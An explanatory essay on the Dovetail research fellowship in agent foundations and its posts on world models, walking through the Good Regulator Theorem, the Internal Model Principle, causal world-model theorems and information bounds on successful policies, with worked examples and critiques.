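# The research posts of the Dovetail fellows: world models, regulators and natural latents

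## Who the Dovetail fellows are and what they set out to show

Dovetail Research is a small group that does mathematical research on agents, meaning systems that steer the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Alex Altair leads it, with Alfred Harwood as co-lead. Researchers in their field, agent foundations, want to define agents precisely enough to prove theorems about them, and to work out what properties a capable agent must have. They have not yet agreed on definitions, and Altair calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" in *About this wiki*.

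Since autumn 2024, Dovetail has paid research fellows for a few months at a time. The fellows publish mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where a lot of theoretical work on AI safety first appears. Their recurring subject is the world model, meaning information about the environment that an agent holds or that an observer could recover from the agent's behaviour. The posts differ in an important way on how much structure this information must have to count as a world model.

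### The fellowship

Altair first tried leading a team in early 2024, at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme for people new to the field. In September 2024, with $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from advanced AI, Altair advertised a paid fellowship at $25 an hour. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025), fourteen people applied, and Altair interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth fellow continued from the camp project. By mid-February 2025 the four had earned about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of research, and Altair extended the three-month fellowship by four months.

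The fellows were near the start of their careers. Dovetail's *Contributors* lists Harwood as having a physics PhD from University College London, José Pedro Faustino as an undergraduate in São Paulo, Dalcy Ku as an undergraduate at Harvard, and Daniel C as a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London.

The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, funded later cohorts. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail, under Harwood's name, among 15 "opportunity seeds", projects with budgets of up to £500,000. Dovetail (2025) then advertised for roughly four to six people, for ten weeks with a possible extension to a year. That cohort worked through the winter, and *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists its members' project talks for January and February 2026, on subjects from computational mechanics to the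 reward hypothesis (the idea that maximising a sum of rewards can express any goal). For summer 2026, Dovetail (2026) sought UK residents for another ten weeks, at £30 an hour, starting by 1 June.

"Fellow" is a slightly loose term for the people who wrote the posts. Harwood began as a fellow and later wrote as co-lead of the programme. Jeremy Gillen worked with Harwood on a Dovetail project.

### Does agent-like behaviour need agent-like insides?

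Most of the fellows' projects grow out of what the group calls the agent structure problem, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent also has the internal structure of one. The question is older than Dovetail. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, the agent foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019, and it became better known when John Wentworth, who also works on agent foundations, described a version and offered a bounty for progress.

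Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to define the two halves of the question, agent-like behaviour and agent structure. Behaviour is what an outsider can see. A system behaves like an agent when its presence pushes events off their default course and towards some target, and the narrower the target it hits, the more agent-like the behaviour. Altair's working hypothesis is that agent structure has three components: a world model, which starts out uninformed and updates on observations; a planning module, which proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes; and a representation of values, which picks out the outcome to pursue. Altair calls something that acts a "policy", meaning a rule for choosing an action given input from the environment, because the term doesn't assume that the system has this structure.

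The policy and the environment take turns. The environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and returns an action, the environment changes state, and the cycle repeats. Suppose we run every policy in some large class in every environment in another large class, score each policy on its performance across all the environments, and discard the low scorers. The question is what the remaining policies look like inside.

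The environments have to vary, or the answer is uninteresting. In mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left wall always gets out, but nobody would credit it with much agency. A worse problem is that for any policy that does well, a giant look-up table could do equally well. The table pairs each possible history of observations with an action, and it contains no planning and no model of anything.

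Altair's main remedy is to cap the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every history, so even with one-bit observations, histories of twenty steps take more than a million rows, while a program that computes the answer can stay short. Another remedy is to widen the class of environments until it produces a history that isn't in the table.

Having dealt with look-up tables, Altair can describe the theorem to aim for. It concerns policies that have run for t steps, fall short of ideal performance by at most δ, and have a description no longer than n. Agent structure is measured on a scale from 0, for a look-up table, to 1, for an ideal agent. Altair hopes for a function ε(t, δ, n) such that every such policy scores at least 1 − ε, with ε going to zero as t grows and δ shrinks. Altair had no definition of that scale or of several other terms, and says this is not yet a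 conjecture, only a description of the form one might take.

Altair suggests other forms for a theorem, and the one closest to what the fellows went on to study is that policies that perform well end up containing a model of their environment.

### Selection theorems

Wentworth calls a result of this kind a selection theorem. It establishes that any system selected for doing well on some criterion, whether by evolution, a training run or a market, must have a certain property or structure. Dalcy's *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the template as agents selected under criterion X have property Y, where Y might be a world model, modularity or a general ability to search for solutions. In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, Harwood checks a result from control theory against the same idea. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), a paper from outside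 Dovetail, proves "selection theorems" showing that an agent with low average regret, meaning a small gap between its score and the best achievable one, must have a world model and a memory that works like a set of beliefs.

Dovetail has an informal argument for expecting world models in particular. Suppose a system reliably pushes the world towards states that rank higher on some ordering, whatever environment it lands in. Different environments call for different actions, so the system must be using its observations to tell which one it is in, and thus it must have some kind of model. The argument relies on a loose sense of "model", as the look-up table shows.

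The Dovetail group expects its theory to help safety by guiding engineers' choices, rather than by giving them numbers to plug in. *How theory can help AI safety* compares the likely results to those of computational complexity theory. A programmer who learns that a problem has no known fast exact algorithm looks for an approximate one, without needing to work out the running time in seconds. Theory can also show what isn't worth trying, as chaos theory gives a strong reason not to forecast the weather a month ahead. The group would like a comparable result about how good or bad a future people should expect if an AI system comes close to maximising a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that doesn't quite match human values. Many researchers' views on AI risk depend on an answer to this question, but no theorem supports that answer. In *Our research agenda*, the group bets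 that mathematicians can turn many parts of the case for existential risk from AI into theorems, which would make the case more precise and perhaps persuade more machine learning engineers.

Dovetail sees a use for either answer to the agent structure problem. If agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, then observing a system's behaviour puts a bound on how agent-like its internal structure is. Developers already train systems to a target level of performance, so something like the required measurement exists. Dovetail's *Defining agents* adds that detecting an agent would probably involve locating its world model and values, which would help researchers who study the internals of trained networks.

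If the implication fails, there can be systems that perform well across many environments with nothing agent-like inside, and Dovetail concludes that such systems would be less dangerous. That doesn't follow, because a table that copies a dangerous agent row by row does the same damage as the agent on every history it covers. Structure makes a difference on inputs that nobody has tried, so a reassuring theorem would have to apply to those.

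### Bits, policies and arrows

The fellows usually measure information about the world in bits. A small example introduces the quantities they use. It rains on half of all days, and a forecast is right three times out of four, on wet and dry days alike. A walker reads the forecast and decides whether to carry an umbrella. W is the weather, F is the forecast and A is the walker's action.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a random variable, in bits:

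H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Before the forecast, rain and dry are equally likely, so H(W) is 1 bit. After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is 3/4 and the entropy drops to 0.811 bits. A forecast of dry weather lowers it by the same amount.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Here I(W;F) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits, so a forecast that is right 75% of the time removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty about the weather. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the weather reduces uncertainty about the forecast by the same amount.

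KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Let P be the walker's probabilities after a forecast of rain (3/4 and 1/4) and Q the probabilities before it (1/2 each). Then D(P‖Q) is 0.189 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.208 bits, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The mutual information was also 0.189 bits, because it always equals the KL divergence of the updated probabilities from the original ones, averaged over everything one might observe.

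The walker's rule is a policy. With two forecasts and two actions, there are 2² = 4 deterministic policies: follow the forecast, do the opposite, always carry the umbrella, or never carry it. In general, n possible observations and m actions give mⁿ deterministic policies. Whether the walker has the umbrella gives 0.189 bits of information about the weather if they follow the forecast, as much as the forecast itself, and none if they always carry it.

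A Bayes net is a diagram of arrows between variables that encodes which are independent given which others. The one for this story is

W → F → A

and it allows the joint probability to factor as P(w, f, a) = P(w) P(f|w) P(a|f). The weather affects the umbrella only by way of the forecast, so W and A are independent given F, or in symbols I(W;A|F) = 0. A stranger who sees the umbrella should raise the probability of rain from 1/2 to 3/4. A stranger who has already read the forecast learns nothing more from the umbrella.

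This also holds for a careless walker who, one time in four at random, does the opposite of what the forecast suggests. The umbrella then raises the probability of rain only to 5/8, and I(W;A) falls to 0.046 bits. Information can be lost along a chain like this, and later steps can't restore it. If the walker also looks out of the window, that adds an arrow straight from W to A, and the independence generally no longer holds.

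The diagram W ← F → A encodes the same independence as the chain, even though forecasts don't cause rain. Statistical independence alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two diagrams.

The walker who follows the forecast acts in a way that tracks the weather, but the whole policy is a look-up table with two rows. Behaviour can reflect information about the world without any real modelling. A theorem about the number of bits of information therefore doesn't establish how a system stores or uses them.

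### What the first cohort wrote

Altair sorts the first cohort's posts into four explainers, two posts with original results, "though they are small", and two opinion pieces. Dovetail's *Our Writings* includes walk-throughs of theorems about regulators and causal world models, a post on how long a program must be to implement a look-up table, and an argument that minds converge on the same concepts because the minds are alike, whatever the world is like.

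The emphasis on explainers was deliberate. Altair thinks most research is poorly explained, partly because skill at finding results has little to do with skill at communicating them, and partly because academic incentives favour papers that are hard to read. Writing an explainer also suits someone starting a project, who has to work through unfamiliar papers anyway and finds the gaps in their understanding by trying to explain them. Altair grants that writing explainers takes time away from new results.

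The fellowship produced no papers. Altair's explanation is "I don't think we got any results yet", which evidently doesn't count small ones. In an experimental project, researchers can train a small model, run a test and write up whatever happens within three months. Agent foundations seems to take longer, and Altair found that bringing people up to speed took about three months, the entire length of the original fellowship. Altair also takes some of the blame as a leader. All four fellows had chosen different projects, so they collaborated less and Altair struggled to follow the technical detail of each. Still, 1,000 hours is about half a working year for one person, so it would have been surprising if that had produced much more.

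Some of the problems in Dovetail's 2025 advert were closer to a finished theorem. One was to adapt a proof by Richens and colleagues that a policy able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Another was an open problem about natural latents, which are hidden variables that account for what several observations have in common. Papers followed on the preprint server arXiv in February 2026, including Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, and Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Both concern what a successful policy reveals about the world it acts in. The first cohort had approached world models through an older result, a theorem about regulators that Conant and Ashby published in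 1970.

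## Must a good regulator contain a model of what it regulates?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claim that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have matching structures. If that were right, it would be the kind of selection theorem Dovetail wants. The paper has more than 1,700 citations but is hard to read, and in late 2024 Harwood wrote *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* to work out what it proves, which is much less than its title implies.

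### The Good Regulator Theorem

The theorem involves three random variables: the system's state S, the regulator's action R and the outcome Z. The regulator observes S exactly and acts according to a policy P(R|S). The action and the state together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). The Bayes net has arrows S → R, S → Z and R → Z.

A regulator counts as good if it meets two conditions. It must make H(Z), the entropy of the outcome, as low as any policy could, and it must avoid "unnecessary complexity", which here means randomising when a policy without randomness would do equally well. Low entropy makes the outcome predictable, but not necessarily desirable. For example, a thermostat that almost always brings the room to 350°F would meet the first condition. Harwood borrows this example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote an earlier primer on the theorem.

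The theorem states that a good regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state, R = f(S).

The proof starts from a fact about entropy. Take two outcomes with probabilities p_a ≥ p_b, and move a small amount of probability δ from the second to the first. The entropy changes at the rate

dH/dδ = log₂ ((p_b − δ)/(p_a + δ))

which is negative, so making a lopsided distribution more lopsided always lowers its entropy.

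Suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes does r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes, z_a and z_b. One of these outcomes, say z_a, is at least as likely overall as the other. If the regulator instead always does r₁ in state s, some probability moves from z_b to z_a, nothing else changes, and H(Z) falls. So a regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy can only randomise between actions that lead to the same outcome. The second test rules that out too, so the regulator must take a single action in each state.

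Harwood works through an example with three abstract states, which is easier to follow as a thermostat. Cold, mild and hot days are equally likely, and the room's temperature depends on the weather and the setting:

| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20°C | 10°C | 0°C |
| Mild | 30°C | 20°C | 10°C |
| Hot | 40°C | 30°C | 20°C |

Suppose the regulator stays off on mild days, cools on hot days, and on cold days tosses a coin to choose between heating and staying off. The room is at 20°C with probability 5/6 and at 10°C with probability 1/6, so H(Z) is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the room is always at 20°C and H(Z) is zero. If there were two identical heaters and the regulator tossed a coin to choose which one to use on cold days, H(Z) would also be zero, and only the second test would count against the coin toss.

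The good regulator here is a table with three rows. Its action reveals the weather, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. In a room so well insulated that it stays at 20°C with everything switched off, a regulator that is always off passes both tests. Its action is a deterministic function of S, but a constant one, so it carries no information about the weather. An isomorphism would need a different action for every state, and the proof shows only that the action is a function of the state.

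Wentworth calls the paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen on a maths paper. In the comments on Harwood's explainer, one reader could hardly believe this was the whole theorem. Harwood quoted the original statement in reply and agreed that it "has nothing to do with modelling and is not very interesting". The explainer's most generous reading is that depending on the system in this way is necessary but not sufficient for modelling it.

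Another reader, Richard Kennaway, objected that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats. A real thermostat measures the room's temperature, Z, and not the weather. Since it also affects that temperature, this makes a loop, and a Bayes net can't contain loops. Harwood answered that the diagram represents a single time step and that many steps could be chained together. But in a chain that described a real thermostat, each action would depend on the previous outcome, and there would still be no arrow from the weather to the regulator. Kennaway seems to be right. The theorem applies to controllers that never check their results, like a dishwasher running its programme, whereas most of the agents people worry about do check them.

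### A regulator that sees only part of the system

Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, published on 4 January 2025, drops two of the original assumptions. The regulator sees only an observation X, which is related to S but may not determine it. For example, if the system is a string of ten bits, the regulator might see only the first five. The outcome can also be partly random, even when S and R are fixed.

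Wentworth had already proved a theorem for this setting, but for a regulator that maximises expected utility, and he wasn't sure it would hold for one that minimises entropy. With utility, the regulator can choose the best action for each observation separately, and together those actions form the best policy. With entropy, the best action for one observation depends on what the regulator does for the others. For example, holding a room at exactly 20°C on cold days and exactly 25°C on hot days gives zero entropy on each kind of day, but the overall entropy is 1 bit if the two are equally common.

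Harwood gets round this by changing the policy at one observation and leaving the rest alone. Suppose that on seeing x₀ the regulator does r_a with probability q and r_b otherwise. Let Q_a be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always did r_a at x₀, and Q_b the distribution if it always did r_b. Then

P(Z) = q Q_a + (1 − q) Q_b

The entropy of a mixture is never less than the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and it is strictly greater if the parts differ. So always doing one of r_a or r_b would give lower entropy than randomising between them, unless Q_a and Q_b are the same, in which case randomising is unnecessary. A good regulator is therefore a deterministic function of X.

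Suppose two observations, x₁ and x₂, lead to the same probabilities for S. For example, a newspaper forecast and a radio forecast might both imply an 80% chance of frost. A regulator that responds to them differently is in effect randomising between two actions for no reason to do with the weather, and the same argument also rules this out. A good regulator's action is therefore a function of P(S|X = x), the distribution over system states given the observation.

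This is closer to a model than anything in the 1970 paper, because the regulator must ignore everything about its observation except what the observation implies about the system. It behaves as if it worked out the probabilities of the system's states and then acted on them. Harwood calls the theorem behavioural, since a table that pairs forecasts with actions also satisfies it, and in some settings a good regulator can still do the same thing whatever it observes. When a reader asked for a practical example, Harwood replied that "it's a toy model", of interest for agent foundations and not for building better thermostats.

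### The Internal Model Principle

Neither theorem involves time, so a regulator could satisfy both without containing anything that tracks how the world changes. The Internal Model Principle, a result from control theory by Wonham and others, seems to require such a component. It is usually summarised as saying that a feedback regulator must have a dynamic model of its environment in its internal structure. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* says that in this summary "every word needs a footnote".

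Harwood and Faustino both explain an abstract version that needs only sets and functions. The environment has a state s and the controller has a state w. A deterministic rule takes each pair (s, w) to the next pair. Some pairs are good. The theorem concerns a controller that has already succeeded, meaning that the system is in a set of good pairs and never leaves it. In Faustino's *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II*, a target moves one square to the right at each step around a ring of N squares. A pursuer moves with it if they are on the same square, and otherwise stays still. A pair is good if they share a square.

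The theorem needs two more conditions. The feedback structure condition requires that, while things are good, the controller's next state depends only on its current state. This is because a standard feedback regulator responds to an error signal and receives nothing from outside when the error is zero. The detectability condition requires that any two different good pairs eventually lead to different controller states, so someone who watched only the controller for long enough could work out where the whole system had started.

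To prove this, suppose two different good pairs had the same controller state. By the feedback condition, all the controller's later states would also be the same in both cases. But then no one could tell the two pairs apart by watching the controller, which contradicts detectability. So each controller state goes with exactly one good pair, and hence with one state of the environment.

If the pursuer is on square 7 of the ring, the target is also on square 7 and will be on square 8 next. Faustino compares this to a dog chasing a beetle. The theorem describes a dog that runs to where the beetle is going to be, rather than one that keeps running to where it was a moment ago.

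The argument depends heavily on detectability. In the first of Faustino's posts, *Distilling the Internal Model Principle*, a robot walks along the number line and the controller registers only whether the robot's position is odd or even. The controller flips between two states in time with the robot, but doesn't record that the robot is getting further away. Detectability fails because the controller can never tell positions 2 and 4 apart. Harwood prefers to treat detectability as a rule for labelling states, in which two cases count as one if the controller never behaves differently in them. The robot then has just two states, odd and even, and the controller models it perfectly. Harwood admits that in some systems this relabelling leaves only one state on each side, which makes the match meaningless.

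The match also holds in only one direction. The controller's state determines the environment's, but two controller states can go with the same environment state unless one merges them by hand. Harwood first wrote that the controller and the environment mirror each other exactly, but after a reader's questions he conceded that this part was "sloppy".

Another reader thought the theorem assumed its conclusion. Harwood replied, "That sounds about right," and added that Wonham's real claim is that the assumptions hold naturally when a controller does its job. Faustino's simplified version supports the reader's objection, because in it the two conditions together are equivalent to a one-to-one match between the controller and what it observes. Faustino also found it very hard to come up with non-trivial examples and asked readers to send some.

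In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, Harwood argues that the theorem's assumptions don't describe agents. An agent's world model ought to change when the world does, but a model in the theorem's sense need not. For example, two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, are perfect models of each other in this sense, but if somebody breaks the clock in Brighton, the one in Aberystwyth carries on as before.

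Imran Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) gives a stranger example. A radioactive rock lies by the sea, where high and low waves alternate every hour. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Later waves don't move the rock. Its radioactivity decays predictably, so the level of radioactivity shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed, and the rock's position shows which kind of wave came first. Together, these reveal whether the current wave is high or low. The rock meets the theorem's conditions and so counts as a model of the sea, though it controls nothing. Thobani concludes that the definition of a model is far too permissive, and that a real model must make predictions that represent the system.

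Most of Harwood's other complaints stem from the feedback condition. A controller that ignores the outside world can match a deterministic environment but would soon lose track of a random one. In many real control systems the error never quite reaches zero, so the controller keeps correcting itself. The theorem also covers only good states, whereas an agent that steers the world out of bad states presumably needs to model those too, and it doesn't require the controller to do anything. Harwood points out that the Good Regulator Theorem has the opposite weakness, since its regulators respond to the world but don't model how it changes. A theorem that combined the two would be more useful than either, but it would have to drop the feedback condition, which is what makes the current proof so short.

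### Ruling out look-up tables

Look-up tables can satisfy the regulator theorems too. Altair addressed this by limiting the length of the program, and Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out how long a table has to be.

Imagine a black box that seems to compute some function. Harwood counts a program as a look-up table if it stores some representation of each input and each output and searches through them, and allows it to compress the entries. Let the table have m entries in total, half of them inputs and half outputs, with the i-th distinct entry appearing nᵢ times. The best possible code gives that entry log₂(m/nᵢ) bits, so common entries get short codes. The table then needs at least

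L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂ (m/nᵢ) = m H(P)

bits, where H(P) is the entropy of an entry picked at random. If the program in the box is shorter than this, it isn't a look-up table.

In Harwood's example, the program is a million bits long and seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs are different, a million-bit table has room for about 63,000 entries. After about 31,500 correct answers, we can rule out a table.

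That still doesn't show that the box computes the intended function, because it might compute another one that agrees on every input tested. It also doesn't rule out a mixture of calculation and lookup. For example, a program could calculate the last digit of a number and then look up that digit's square in a table of ten rows. Harwood accepts this as really computing the function, since finding the last digit captures something important about the function.

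The bound also depends on how a look-up table is defined. A program that stores one-bit answers for the numbers 0 to 1,023 in order needs only 1,024 bits for them, because each answer's position shows which input it belongs to. Harwood's formula gives about 13,300 bits for the same function because it requires the table to store every input. Most programmers would call the shorter version a look-up table, and the result doesn't rule it out.

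One reader doubted that this matters, arguing that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood answered that knowing how a program works helps to predict what it will do on new inputs. Even so, the post rightly calls its result a "very weak!" selection theorem, because a short program that isn't a table could be almost anything, with or without a world model.

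### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Dalcy's *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* covers a newer theorem with a stronger conclusion, which Dalcy calls the "Causal Good Regulator Theorem". Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps performing well across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

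In the theorem, the world is a Bayes net whose arrows represent causes, with one node for the agent's decision and one for its utility. The agent is a "policy oracle", which takes a description of a change to the environment and returns a policy for the new situation. Its regret, here the shortfall in expected utility, must be at most δ after every allowed change. The other two main assumptions are that no single policy is best in every version of the environment, and that the decision affects utility directly, without first changing anything else that utility depends on.

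Under these assumptions, in almost all such worlds, an observer who can question an agent with zero regret can reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything upstream of utility. If the agent has a small regret δ, and some further assumptions hold, the observer can recover part of the diagram, with errors in the probabilities that grow in proportion to δ.

The method looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a walker's utility by 1 and getting wet lowers it by 4. An observer who knows this wants to find p, the probability of rain that the walker's choices imply. The observer proposes a mixed change to the world that leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise forces it to be dry. Rain then has probability qp, and carrying the umbrella is the better choice when 4qp > 1. If the walker switches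 at q = 1/2, p must be 1/2. Richens and Everitt first use such switching points to find the probabilities for the direct causes of utility, then for the causes of those, and so on up the diagram.

Dalcy's second post, *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, goes through the proof in detail, while the summary objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the oracle is told about them. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder than coping with a known one, so an agent that can do it from its senses alone must also have learned the causal model. This answers the objection for agents that capable, but it makes the theorem's condition even harder to meet.

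Dalcy's other main objection is that "world model" is misleading, because the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the reconstructed diagram, or anything like it, when it decides. The observer chooses the variables, so asking a person about salt intake and blood pressure would produce a different diagram from asking the same person about diet and life expectancy. A model inside the person's head shouldn't depend on which questions the observer asked. Dalcy thinks the theorem is better understood as a way to find out what an agent's behaviour implies about cause and effect, and suggests trying it on people and language models.

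Dalcy also calls the assumption about direct effects "pretty major". It excludes any agent that gets what it wants by changing its surroundings first, such as a robot that picks up a tool before using it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version of the theorem without this assumption.

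## How much a successful policy reveals about its environment

The regulator theorems don't quantify how much a regulator must know, and a regulator that does the same thing whatever it observes can satisfy them. In later work, the Dovetail fellows start with a policy that does well and try to determine how many bits of information about the environment its actions must contain, or how accurately an observer could reconstruct the environment from those actions.

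### The price of removing entropy

Two Dovetail explainers cover a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. The environment starts in a state X, the policy takes an action A, and X and A together determine the next state Y, perhaps with some randomness. A policy is "blind" if its action is independent of X and "sighted" if it isn't. Earplugs are blind because they muffle whatever sound arrives, while noise-cancelling headphones are sighted because they pick up the incoming sound and play its inverse.

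Success here means removing entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). The theorem is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

where ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove, from any starting distribution. If a policy removes more than that, its actions must share at least the excess, in bits, with the environment.

Suppose X is a fair bit and the next state is X xor A, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. A blind policy can keep the bit, flip it or randomize it, but the result is still a fair bit. A blind policy can't reduce the entropy of a biased bit either, so ΔH_blind is 0. The policy A = X always produces 0, so it removes 1 bit of entropy. It has 1 bit of mutual information with X, the minimum needed to remove that much entropy.

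The proof looks only at the occasions when the policy takes some particular action a. On those occasions X has the distribution P(X|a), and a blind policy that always did a would get the same results from that starting distribution. So

H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ ΔH_blind

Averaging over actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH_blind. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about Y, so H(Y) can replace H(Y|A). Adding I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides gives the theorem. The baseline has to cover every starting distribution because P(X|a) could be any of them.

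The bound can be loose. In one of the explainers' examples, a computer picks a random five-bit string and the policy guesses it. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong one leaves it alone. The best blind guess reduces the entropy only from 5 bits to 4.94. But if the string were equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, always guessing 11111 would remove one bit, so ΔH_blind is 1. A policy that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the fifth reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem guarantees that this policy has at least 1.17 bits of information, but it actually has 4. An observer can get a better bound by running the policy only on strings that end in 1. It guesses all of these correctly and removes 4 bits of entropy, so it must have at least 3 bits of information.

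A policy can also have information and still fail. One that always guesses the exact opposite of the string has all 5 bits of information about the string but never changes anything.

The theorem is least useful when the environment has something like a reset button. If one action turns every string into 00000, a blind policy that always takes that action removes all 5 bits, so even perfect performance couldn't show that a policy is sighted.

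### From entropy to goals

Most agents want a particular outcome, not just a predictable one. In the comments on the second explainer, a reader tried replacing entropy with expected utility and found that no policy could beat the blind baseline. Someone replied that expected utility is an average over pairs of states and actions, and one of those pairs gives the biggest gain. The baseline can choose its own starting distribution, so it starts in that state for certain and always takes that action. In a password-guessing game, the blind policy could assume that the password is the one it's about to guess. This doesn't work with entropy, because a state that is already certain has no entropy to remove. The person who replied had also tried to prove a utility version and got stuck at the same point.

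In summer 2026 a Dovetail fellow found a version that does work for goals, by changing both the baseline and the measure of success. The goal is a probability distribution g over outcomes. In state x, the policy produces outcomes with some distribution P_x. Its loss L is the KL divergence D(g‖P_x), averaged over states. Theorem 1 compares the policy with a blurred copy of itself, which takes each action just as often overall but ignores the state. If the copy's loss is L_blurred, then

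I(X;A) ≥ L_blurred − L − correction

where the correction shrinks to zero along with L, roughly as √L. The full theorem also lets the blurred copy see part of the state, and counts only the information that the real policy has beyond that.

If blurring makes the loss much worse, the original policy's actions must have depended heavily on the state. The blurred copy is blind, so its loss is at least L_blind, the lowest loss that any blind policy can achieve with the same distribution over states. A corollary, Theorem 1a, replaces L_blurred with L_blind. Unlike Touchette and Lloyd's baseline, L_blind doesn't allow the choice of an easy start. An observer can also calculate it without knowing which actions the policy takes.

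In the post's umbrella example, it rains on half of all days. The agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home, and its goal is to be out with an umbrella on rainy days and without one on dry days. The loss in each kind of weather is −log₂ of the probability of success. A blind policy does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella would succeed on just as many days, but its loss is infinite because it is certain to fail on dry days. The measure differs from ordinary expected utility in this respect.

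Suppose the agent succeeds 99% of the time in either weather, for a loss of 0.0145 bits. Without the correction, the theorem would require 0.986 bits of information. But an agent that makes the wrong choice about the umbrella on a random 1% of days has only 0.919 bits, so the theorem would be false without some correction. With k equally likely states, and measuring everything in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), one valid form of the inequality is

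L_blind ≤ L + I + 2√(L·I) + ln k · √(L/2)

For the umbrella this guarantees at least 0.71 bits.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem guarantees nothing in this example. The outcome is just whether the agent is out and suitably equipped, so a blind agent that always stays at home makes the outcome perfectly predictable and removes 1 bit of entropy. The agent that succeeds 99% of the time removes only 0.92 bits.

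The new version can also handle goals that call for unpredictable behaviour. A good poker player, for example, mixes raising, calling and folding, because an opponent could exploit a player who always did the same thing. The post adds a procedure for calculating L_blind. It starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly reweights them. The author acknowledges that the procedure isn't new, but it makes the bound usable, whereas ΔH_blind is often hard to calculate because it ranges over every starting distribution. The author reports using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "significantly" to help with the proofs, and says that a human wrote the entire post.

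### One reward function gives n log m bits

Both theorems concern a single action, whereas Harwood and colleagues consider a policy that collects reward over many steps, and they get an exact figure instead of a bound. The environment has n states and m actions, and a table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action. The observer begins with a uniform prior over all such tables. Rewards depend only on the state and can't be the same in every state. The policy is deterministic, has no memory and takes the current state as input.

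Under these assumptions, learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With n = 3 states and m = 4 actions, there are 4³ = 64 policies, so the observer gains 6 bits. This amount doesn't depend on the rewards, or on whether the agent discounts future reward, averages it over time or adds it up over a fixed number of steps, except in some one-step problems.

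The argument uses symmetry. Suppose two policies differ only in the first state, where one does a and the other does b. If we swap the effects of a and b in that state, the second policy gets the same results in the changed environment as the first did in the original. So every environment where the first policy is optimal has a matching one where the second is. Swapping doesn't alter volumes in the space of environments, so the two policies are optimal in equal shares of it. For policies that differ in several states, the same argument works with several swaps.

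Ties between policies almost never happen, so they don't affect this argument. The difference between two policies' total rewards is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing, for any two policies, an environment in which they earn different total rewards. The 64 policies therefore divide the space of environments into 64 equal parts, and learning which part the environment is in gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

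Suppose a room is either warm or cold, the reward is higher when it's warm, and the agent can press one of two buttons. The optimal policy presses whichever button is more likely to lead to a warm room, so an observer learns 2 bits, one for which button is better when the room is warm and one for which is better when it's cold. The observer doesn't learn whether the better button works 99% of the time or 51%. With 3 states and 4 actions, the optimal policy provides 6 bits, which reveal little about the 24 independent numbers in the table of transition probabilities.

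The abstract describes the result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" needed for optimality, although the paper does not address how an agent stores the information. Calling this information a model seems a stretch. A look-up table that lists one of m actions for each of n states takes exactly n log₂ m bits to write down, so it contains everything the theorem requires.

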